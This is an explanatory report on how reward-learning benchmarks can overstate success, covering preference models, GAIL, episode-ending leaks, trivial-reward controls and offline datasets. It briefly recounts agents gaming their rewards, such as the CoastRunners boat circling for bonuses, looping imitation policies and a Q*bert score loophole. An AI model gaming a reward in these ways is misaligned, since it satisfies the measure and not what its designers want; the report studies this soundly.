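# Which environment properties make reward learning look easier than it is

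## What reward learning is and what a high score is taken to show

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what it should pursue from people's comparisons or demonstrations, instead of from a reward that a programmer wrote. Researchers turned to it because good rewards are hard to write. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a faithful summary, though most people can tell a better one from a worse one. The approach now matters far outside robotics, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences.

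Much of the evidence that reward learning works comes from testbeds. A testbed consists of an environment, its data, a source of feedback and a scoring rule. Some testbeds have features that produce a good score even when the agent has learned little about the reward, so interpreting a good score requires knowing what produced it.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated one-legged robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action (how hard to drive each joint). The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the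 policy to increase the expected return.

Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate reward of the same size when γ = 0.99, and about 61% as much when γ = 0.995.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody writes the reward as code, and the code can fail to capture what they want. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It raised its score by circling forever to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Reward learning replaces the code with a learned reward function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to human judgments. The agent then trains on the function's output as it would on any other reward.

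### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned reward over clip A, and R(B) for clip B. The model sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

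Suppose the network gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the choice the person made. It is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Fitting the reward means changing the network until the total loss over all comparisons is low. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the two sums is nearly three times as large for a vote for B as for a vote for A, because the network gave B a lower probability.

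*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. It also allows for mistakes by assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.73 above to 0.71.

The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding 10 to the reward of every step changes the sums to 32 and 31 but leaves the prediction at 0.73. A vote also doesn't settle which step of a clip deserved the credit, because rewards of 2, 0 and 0 for clip A would fit equally well. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) treats this ambiguity about credit as a core weakness of existing methods, because the agent trains on the reward of single steps while the votes constrain only whole clips.

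For language models, two answers to the same prompt replace the clips, and the learned reward is called a reward model. Annotators choose the answer they prefer, and further training makes answers with a high predicted reward more likely, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations, and it learns no reward. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Small errors compound. A cloned driving policy that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path reaches states the demonstrations never covered, has no good guide to action there, and drifts further. Cloning is also a useful baseline because it learns no reward, so a method meant to learn one from demonstrations should show some advantage over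 it.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Most versions alternate two steps, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Roughly, the algorithm finds the policy that a candidate reward would produce, then adjusts the reward to bring that policy closer to the demonstrations. The hope is that a reward generalises better than a list of actions, since it can be used to choose actions in places the demonstrator never visited. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the main obstacle, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

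Adversarial imitation trains a policy without searching for a finished reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced its best-known form, GAIL. GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given state-action pair came from the policy rather than the expert. The policy is trained to minimise log D, which acts as a cost, meaning a reward with its sign reversed. A pair with D = 0.9 costs −0.11 and a pair with D = 0.2 costs −1.61, so lowering the cost steers the policy towards pairs that look like the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks. If the policy ever matches the expert completely, the best possible discriminator outputs one half everywhere. A constant signal contains no information about the goal, so GAIL can succeed at imitation without producing a usable reward.

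### Four families of testbed

Researchers run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that lets an agent play these old console games from the screen image. The true reward, meaning the one built into the testbed, is the game's score.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents control jointed bodies such as a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. In the standard tasks, the true reward is a short formula based on distances, positions and speeds. This report groups robot-arm suites with MuJoCo. One of these is Meta-World, in which a simulated arm manipulates objects. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes Meta-World as widely used.

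In gridworlds and similar environments, an agent moves between a small number of cells or states. Researchers can often compute the best policy exactly, and each environment can isolate one difficulty. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a suite of such diagnostic tasks. In one, the agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the centre and stay there. It observes two coordinates and 20 numbers of pure noise, so the task tests whether the method can ignore the noise.

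Unlike the other three, language tasks usually have no built-in reward. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) measured success by how often people preferred a model's summary. By that measure, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback outperformed a model with 12 billion that had only supervised training.

### The hidden-reward protocol

To evaluate reward learning in the families that do have a true reward, researchers usually take a benchmark from ordinary reinforcement learning, hide its reward from the learner, and supply comparisons or demonstrations instead. They fit a reward to this data, train a policy on the learned reward, and score the policy with the true reward.

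The recipe is easy to apply and exact, and an agent trained on the true reward from the start provides a natural ceiling. The true reward often generates the feedback as well. Ho and Ermon produced their "experts" by ordinary training on the true costs of nine control tasks. In preference work, a simulated judge, a program that consults the true reward, often replaces the person, a practice Dong, He and colleagues (2026) call standard in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*. When people do supply the labels, the scoring usually stays the same. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, uses crowdsourced comparisons for simulated walking and maze tasks and reports the benchmark's own normalised score.

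Normalising makes scores comparable across tasks. The usual formula is

(return of the policy − return of a random policy) / (return of the expert − return of a random policy)

so that 0 means random behaviour and 1 means expert behaviour. If a random policy earns 20, the expert 3,000 and the new policy 2,400, the normalised score is about 0.80. On this kind of scale Ho and Ermon found that GAIL almost always reached at least 0.7 on the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher, a task of moving an arm to a target. On the humanoid it equalled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got past 0.6. On Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL did.

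A score of zero on this scale marks an agent that acts at random, which is a much lower bar than an agent trained on a useless reward. Suppose, in the example above, that an agent trained with a reward of zero at every step already scored 0.50. The feedback would then account for only 0.30 of the reported 0.80. A training run that replaces the learned reward with zero, a constant, random numbers or some other uninformative signal is called a trivial-reward control. Such a control is useful, according to Shah and colleagues, because designers built these benchmarks to be hard for reinforcement learning, and the environment may itself carry information about the desired behaviour.

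### The model case: Christiano and colleagues

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set the pattern for much of the later work. Three processes ran in parallel. The agent acted in the environment and trained on the current learned reward. A human judge compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, with priority given to pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagreed. The networks were refitted to all the judgments collected so far. Most judges were contractors who read a sentence or two about the task and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

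On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as a simulated judge's to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were significantly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk.

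The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each and gave a much more uneven picture:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Labels from a simulated judge matched or came close to ordinary training, even with 3,300 of them |
| Seaquest | Simulated labels eventually came near ordinary training, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Simulated labels came near ordinary training; with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
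| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated labels never matched ordinary training, though the agents improved substantially |
| Enduro | Human labels beat ordinary training with the same algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking |

On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. The two laboratories' summaries differ in tone. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports superhuman results on Enduro and complete failure on Qbert and Breakout. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) stresses strong and sometimes superhuman play in many of the environments.

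The most famous result, a simulated hopper that learned to do backflips, has no score because no true reward for backflips existed. The evidence is a video, which the researchers judged themselves. The hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that it produced a less elegant flip.

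The headline numbers warrant some caution. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single training run, whereas the simulated-judge curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. On two of the eight robot tasks, an author gave the feedback. The team did take more care than many successors to remove hints from the environment. They blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games and removed episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour. However, they did not report a trivial-reward control. Their comparison runs used the true reward or a simulated judge, which shows how close the method came to the ceiling but not how far the agent would have got without feedback.

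### Four claims behind one number

Readers use a high score under the hidden-reward protocol to support four claims, which need different evidence.

A high score directly supports the claim that the policy performs well, provided that the true reward measures what people want from the task. In CoastRunners, the true reward did not measure this.

A high score is taken to show that the feedback was needed. No score can establish this alone, because it is a claim about what would have happened without useful feedback. Testing it requires a second run in which the feedback is missing or worthless.

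A high score is weak evidence that a method recovered the true reward, and this has been known for a long time. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm for learning a task from an expert and showed that its policy comes close to the expert's performance, even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which made it easier to learn from. If so, the learned reward was a good training signal because it differed from the true one. Such differences can also cause failures. In Pong, when all the comparisons came at the start of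 training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies.

A high score is also taken to show that the method will work in other environments, with human judges instead of simulated ones, or on tasks for which nobody can write a reward. This is usually the reason for doing the experiment, but it is the claim that the score supports least. Freire and colleagues tested an implementation of the 2017 method on a task with ten two-way choices in a row, which gave a reward only if all ten were right. It earned lower returns there than methods that learned from demonstrations, probably because it had to find the right sequence by chance before anyone could prefer it. The task is far simpler than controlling a simulated ant, so how hard a task looks to a person is a poor guide to whether the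 method will work on it.

Each check below tests at least one of these claims. The first checks look for leaks in the environment and the data, and the later ones examine the learned reward itself.

| Order | Check | Claim most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the end of an episode give the reward away? | The feedback was needed |
| 2 | Do the recorded data already contain the behaviour? | The feedback was needed |
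| 3 | How often does the environment signal progress? | The feedback was needed; the result will carry over |
| 4 | Would a memorised sequence of actions do? | The policy performs well; the result will carry over |
| 5 | How far ahead does the agent have to look? | The result will carry over |
| 6 | Can the judge see the goal, and is the judge simulated? | The result will carry over |
| 7 | Does the learned reward still work in a changed environment? | The method recovered the reward; the result will carry over |

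## Check whether the end of an episode gives the reward away

In many testbeds, an episode ends when a particular event occurs instead of after a fixed number of steps. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, where the agent tries to get an underpowered car up a hill, it ends when the car reaches the top. Designers choose these events because they mark failure or success, so the ending gives information about the true reward even when the researcher has hidden it.

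### Why the sign of the reward can be enough

An agent collects nothing after an episode ends. Suppose the learned reward is the same number c at every step. An episode of T steps then has a discounted return of

c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward of c = 1 per step, an episode of 10 steps returns about 9.6 and an episode of 200 steps about 86.6. An agent that maximises this return learns to keep the episode going, which is the whole task in CartPole. With c = −1 the returns are −9.6 and −86.6, so the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as it can, and MountainCar requires nothing else. Neither constant contains any information about the pole or the hill. According to the documentation of imitation, a library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, an agent can solve both tasks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

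The leak depends on episodes having different lengths. If every trajectory from a given state lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the lengths differ, two rewards that differ only by a constant can have different best policies, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. Votes comparing clips of equal length can't determine this constant, so in a variable-length task something other than the votes determines whether staying alive increases the return.

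### Why looping can beat the expert

GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, has a related problem, because its reward has a fixed sign before it has learned anything. Minimising log D, where a high D marks a step as the policy's own, is the same as maximising a reward of −log D, which is never negative. Some implementations use log(1 − D) instead, which is never positive. (Many papers define D the other way round, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formulas.)

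*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-state example to show how the positive version can make imitation fail. From the first state, s₁, the agent can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s₁. The expert goes straight from s₁ to s₂ to the goal. Another policy goes back once, so it passes through s₁ and s₂ twice.

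Write r(s₁) for the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂, and r(s₂) for the reward for moving from s₂ to the goal. The expert never steps back, so a fully trained discriminator gives the backward step D = 1 and a reward of zero. The two returns are

expert: r(s₁) + γ r(s₂)

one loop: r(s₁) + 0 + γ² r(s₁) + γ³ r(s₂)

The expert's route has the higher return only if γ² r(s₁) + γ³ r(s₂) < γ r(s₂). Collecting the r(s₂) terms and dividing by γ² gives

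r(s₁) < [(1 − γ²) / γ] r(s₂)

With γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.0199/0.99, or about 0.02, so the first move's reward would have to be less than about a fiftieth of the last move's.

The discriminator's actual values don't come close to satisfying the inequality. The move out of s₁ makes up half of both the expert's and the looping policy's steps, so D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's, so D = 1/3. In base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these moves are about 0.3 and 0.477. The inequality requires 0.3 to be smaller than 0.01. The expert's route returns 0.77 and the looping route 1.06. With these rewards, the expert's route would have the higher return only if the discount factor were below about 0.73, but a standard value is 0.99.

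A better discriminator would not help. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) considered an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and none for any other. An agent can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever. This yields more reward than finishing the task whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618.

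Whether the bias helps or hurts depends on the task. A reward that is always positive rewards survival, which raises the score of a hopper that has to stay upright and lowers the score of an arm that should reach a block quickly. A reward that is always negative has the opposite effects. AIRL, a relative of GAIL, uses log(1 − D) − log D, which can take either sign. However, Kostrikov and colleagues observed that its values tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. They also observed that agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

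### A learned reward for the state after the end

As a remedy, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed to stop fixing the value of an ended episode at zero. They add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. They add it to both the expert's and the agent's episodes and mark it with an extra number in the observation. The discriminator then learns a reward for it, as for any other state. With γ = 0.99, a reward of x at every step in the absorbing state adds up to a discounted total of 99x, so the agent can have a strong incentive to end the episode or to avoid ending it.

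In two tasks, a simulated robot arm had to touch or push a block, and people gave demonstrations in virtual reality. The corrected method quickly learned to imitate these demonstrations. The positive reward without the correction failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

The correction removes the bias caused by the reward's sign, but the end of an episode still reveals information about the task's reward. If the expert's hopper never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's episodes, so the discriminator gives it a low reward and the agent learns not to fall. The agent still benefits from a rule that a programmer wrote to detect falls. According to the imitation library's documentation, the correction only ensures that all algorithms can exploit this information equally well. That makes a comparison between two algorithms fairer, but it doesn't show that either would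 work in a task without such a rule.

### What the controls found

Kostrikov and colleagues tested an agent whose reward came from an untrained discriminator. The discriminator output 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and used no demonstrations. On MuJoCo's Hopper task, this agent scored around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with demonstrations. Gymnasium's *Hopper* page gives a cap of 1,000 steps per episode, so the agent earned about one point per step if it survived to the cap. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, which could account for much of that score.

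Freire and colleagues built two of their diagnostic tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to isolate this effect. The agent can move between two states until ten steps have passed, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep the episode going in the first task and end it early in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. A researcher who tried only one task could have concluded that one implementation was excellent and another broken.

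One implementation of preference learning succeeded in some runs and failed in others on tasks where all clips of equal length have the same true reward. Comparing these clips gave the agent no information, so it kept its randomly initialized reward.

The arbitrary constant can also matter when the comparisons are informative. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied its effect in 90 small gridworlds, with a simulated judge that preferred clips closer to the best possible decisions. They looked at loops, which are sequences of moves that return to their starting point. If some loop has a positive total under the learned reward, an agent that doesn't discount will never end the episode, because it can keep collecting that reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode whether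 or not the task calls for it.

To measure the damage, they compared two ways of using the same learned function. One treated it as a reward and trained an agent to maximise its sum over time. The other picked the action with the highest value at each step, a choice that adding a constant to the function cannot change. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, but the sign of the best loop's reward predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps from the absorbing state to the clips reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

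#### Tasks that can end in several ways

A constant reward is less useful when an episode can end in either success or failure. Jena and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has already opened the red one. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal or a strip of lava. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

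| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GAIL, positive reward | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| GAIL, negative reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
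| GAIL, reward of either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On Empty, a constant negative reward gets a perfect score without any demonstrations, so a perfect score there isn't evidence that the demonstrations helped. On DistShift, the constant gets 0.65 and GAIL with the negative reward gets 0.85, so the demonstrations account for much less than the full 0.85. RedBlueDoors is the most informative of the five environments because the constant never succeeds there.

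Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy did poorly on GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to its single absorbing state, which doesn't distinguish between ending at the right door and ending at a wrong one. They recommend AIRL's form of reward, which can be positive or negative, and call it unbiased. But their tasks all favour finishing quickly, so a reward that tended to be negative early in training would do little harm. They also trained each method only three times, and the results varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little.

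#### Paying an Atari agent to stay alive

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, ran one of the clearest trivial-reward controls. Their method, D-REX, clones a policy from mediocre demonstrations, then makes the clone act at random more and more often. It ranks the resulting play on the assumption that noisier play is worse, and fits a reward to that ranking. For Atari, they used a function to make this reward positive at every step. They saw that this alone might produce good scores, since most Atari games reward players who stay alive, so they trained another agent in the same way with a reward of +1 per step.

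| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games. The constant reward also did so in three of them (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert) without using any demonstrations, and in Space Invaders it beat the average demonstration. Beating the demonstrator in these games is therefore weak evidence of reward learning, especially in Q*bert, where D-REX also exploited a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. In Pong, the constant reward did better than D-REX, though both scored below the demonstrator.

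Enduro and Seaquest provide the best evidence for D-REX. In both games, an episode continues indefinitely if the agent does nothing, so a survival bonus is useless. D-REX nearly doubled the best demonstration's score in Enduro and beat it by about 11% in Seaquest. However, Brown and colleagues helped it by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing for 500 steps, ranked below all the others. They had found that the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and that the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. They acknowledge that the added recordings put some knowledge of the games into the reward.

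The D-REX paper reports the control only for Atari. On Hopper, its demonstrations averaged 1,029, about the same as Kostrikov and colleagues' agent scored with an untrained discriminator. The two experiments used different training algorithms, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that matching the demonstrator would have been very weak evidence of reward learning. D-REX averaged 2,072 on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

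The sign of the reward has the same effect when training a language model. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) comes from the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so shorter answers get higher totals unless a baseline corrects for length. Removing the baseline often lowered the win rate by 10 to 15 points.

### How to run the check

The first step is to make every episode last the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, already work this way. For others, the seals toolkit provides versions of common benchmarks without informative episode endings or visible scores. Its *Utilities* page describes two ways to convert an environment. One moves the agent into an absorbing state, where its actions have no effect until time runs out. The other hides the ending and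 restarts the environment immediately. The imitation library raises an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference learner on variable-length episodes. It skips this check for behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and cannot exploit the ending.

Atari games need an extra precaution because the usual training set-up treats each lost life as the end of an episode. Christiano and colleagues hid both lost lives and episode ends from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game. Brown and colleagues blacked out the number of lives on the screen that their reward network saw.

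The second step is to train the same algorithm, with the same settings and number of runs, on a constant reward of +1 and then on −1, ideally in both the original and the fixed-length version. In the original version, the better of the two scores estimates how much the ending alone contributes. A method should clearly exceed that score before anyone credits its performance to the feedback. In the fixed-length version, neither constant favours one behaviour over another, so a high score suggests that there is a different leak or that almost any policy can do the task.

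Researchers sometimes have a good reason to keep the original endings. The imitation library's documentation gives the example of a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube and whose episodes end if it falls over. The endings reveal that falls are bad, which helps a little, but most of the problem remains. According to the documentation, researchers should still disclose the leak prominently.

### What can go wrong

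Reward normalisation can make the control run meaningless. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted their learned rewards to have a mean of zero, which would turn a constant reward of +1 at every step into zero. The control run has to omit this shift so that the agent receives the constant reward.

A penalty for ending an episode can give away the same information as the ending itself. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the endings with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the permitted range, such as by falling. The agent never received this penalty directly and had to learn about it from comparisons, so the penalty didn't give the reward away. If the researcher instead adds the penalty to the reward that the agent trains on, the agent gets the same help as it did from the endings. It also gets this help if the learned reward is positive during the episode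 and the absorbing state has a fixed reward of zero, so the learned reward has to cover the absorbing state too.

Recent robotics work uses such aids openly because it aims to build working robots, not to test reward learning. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move using human motion, adds a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early endings. *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, compares a hand-tuned penalty with an approach based on the agent's own value estimates. On a standing-up task, the second approach led to fewer bad endings and varied less between runs. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, an episode ends when the body strays too far from the recording. Because this ending rule contains the demonstration, even a constant positive reward would encourage the agent to follow the recording. These are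 sensible engineering choices, but scores from such systems are weak evidence of whether a learned reward was needed.

Hiding the ending and restarting can create the opposite problem. In CartPole, the agent would get a fresh upright pole after each fall, so it would lose almost no reward by falling. This may be why Christiano and colleagues had their simulated judge count a penalty at the end of each Atari game except Pong.

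Fixed-length episodes also need careful handling of the time limit. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can face two situations that look identical but have different values. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) show that mishandled limits lead to worse policies and unstable training. If the limit is part of the task, they recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. If it exists only for convenience in training, the algorithm should estimate the value of what would have come after the cut-off instead of treating it as a real end.

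A score that falls after the conversion to fixed-length episodes doesn't prove that the method relied on the leak. Early endings also save time, because the agent doesn't spend thousands of steps lying on the ground. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train on the true reward in both versions. If the score from that training also falls, the fixed-length version is harder for reasons unrelated to reward learning.

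Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) made this comparison in *Can we hop in general?*, using three versions of Hopper: the standard Gym version, the same version without early endings, and the DeepMind Control Suite version, which has no early endings, an extra joint and a different reward. They trained three algorithms on the true reward, with 30 runs for each. SAC and ALM scored about the same in Gym with and without early endings, while MBPO did poorly without them. On the DeepMind version, SAC did much worse and the other two got no reward. Early endings therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two suites, at least for SAC and ALM.

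These three algorithms already had the true reward, so they had little to learn from the leak. The fourth algorithm in the study, DIAYN, had no reward and was trained to find behaviours that a discriminator could tell apart. In its original experiments on the Gym version, it learned a variety of hopping movements. On the DeepMind version, the hopper instead moved straight into a distinct pose and stayed there. Voelcker and colleagues attribute the change to the lack of early endings, but the two versions also differ in other ways, and the paper does not report DIAYN results on the modified Gym version.

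## Check whether the recorded data already contain the behaviour

Many preference-learning experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent never acts during training and an algorithm produces a policy from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and outcomes. The researcher fits a reward to comparisons between recorded clips, attaches the predicted reward to every recorded step, and runs the offline algorithm on the labelled data. If competent policies produced the recordings, an algorithm that stays close to those policies can perform well whatever reward the researcher attaches.

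### Why offline algorithms keep close to the data

When an agent that can act overrates an action, it tries the action, gets less reward than it estimated, and corrects the estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, so one inflated estimate for an unrecorded action can ruin its policy. Offline algorithms guard against this with pessimism. Some treat unrecorded actions as if they would turn out badly, and others penalise policies that stray from the recorded behaviour.

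Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Each action's weight is exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the return that followed the action minus the usual return from that state, and β controls how much the advantage matters. With β = 1, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 2.7, and an advantage of −1 gives about 0.37. If the reward is zero everywhere, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) points out that AWR then becomes behavioural cloning. Cloning may be enough for the task if the recordings come from an expert.

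A constant reward has the same effect if all recordings from a given state last equally long. If they don't, a positive constant gives longer recordings more weight, which is the offline version of the leak from episode endings.

### Removing the reward from D4RL

D4RL is a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Each dataset's name gives the task and the source of the recordings. HalfCheetah-random comes from a random policy, HalfCheetah-medium from a partly trained one and HalfCheetah-expert from a fully trained one. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience an agent gathered while still learning, and the "medium-expert" datasets combine medium and expert recordings.

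Shin and colleagues ran AWR on 17 of these datasets with the true reward, with the dataset's average reward at every step, and with a reward of zero. They trained three times in each condition. To summarise the results, they defined a degradation percentage:

100 × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W)

T is the return with the true reward. B and W are the best and worst of the returns from the constant reward, the zero reward and a random policy. A low percentage means the task hardly needs a reward.

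On HalfCheetah-medium, the true reward gave a return of 4,096, the constant reward 3,984 and the random policy −286. The degradation is 112 / 4,382, or about 2.5%. On Maze2D-umaze, where a ball must reach a target in a small maze, the corresponding returns were 104.4, 56.5 and 49.5. The degradation is 47.9 / 54.9, or about 87%.

Twelve of the 17 datasets fell below the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues set for a useful test of reward learning. The other five were two Maze2D datasets, a traffic-merging task, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen objects.

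Two of these five are doubtful choices. HalfCheetah-random is almost exactly at the threshold, and AWR got a return of only 11 there with the true reward. Another offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), got 3,141 from the same recordings.

The Kitchen figures are hard to interpret because the paper rounds scores to one decimal place. On Kitchen-complete, the true reward and the zero reward both score 0.3, which implies 0% degradation, but the paper reports 25%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 0.34 and 0.255 would give 25%. Rounding cannot explain Kitchen-mixed, where the paper reports 16.7% degradation even though the constant reward scored higher (0.5) than the true reward (0.3). The paper may have swapped the percentages for Kitchen-mixed and Kitchen-partial. With the three other algorithms that Shin and colleagues tried, degradation on Kitchen-complete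 was only 0%, 12% and 14%.

A low degradation percentage can also mean that the run with the true reward failed. On Maze2D-medium, BEAR returned 18.6 with the true reward, below the random policy's 44.8, so the degradation was 0%. Similarly, on HalfCheetah-expert, AWR returned 468 with the true reward, far less than it got from the medium recordings. BEAR gives clearer evidence on that dataset, returning 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the constant reward.

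### Learned rewards that score no better than a constant

Shin and colleagues also tested their own preference-learning method. It picks recorded clips on which several reward networks disagree, and a judge compares them. In the table below, the judge is simulated. The last two columns use a scale on which the random policy scores 0 and AWR with the true reward scores 100. The values for the constant reward follow from the published returns.

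| Dataset | Degradation | Constant reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 2.5% | 97 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 4.6% | 95 | 100 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 104 | 94 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 87% | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86% | −16 | 86 |

The maze results are clearly stronger evidence for the learned reward than the HalfCheetah results, although the maze scores are lower. Without the constant-reward column, the learned reward would look most successful on HalfCheetah. On Maze2D-umaze, it scored about 80 points more than the constant reward and needed only about ten comparisons. On HalfCheetah-medium, it scored about six points more, and on Hopper-medium the constant reward did better.

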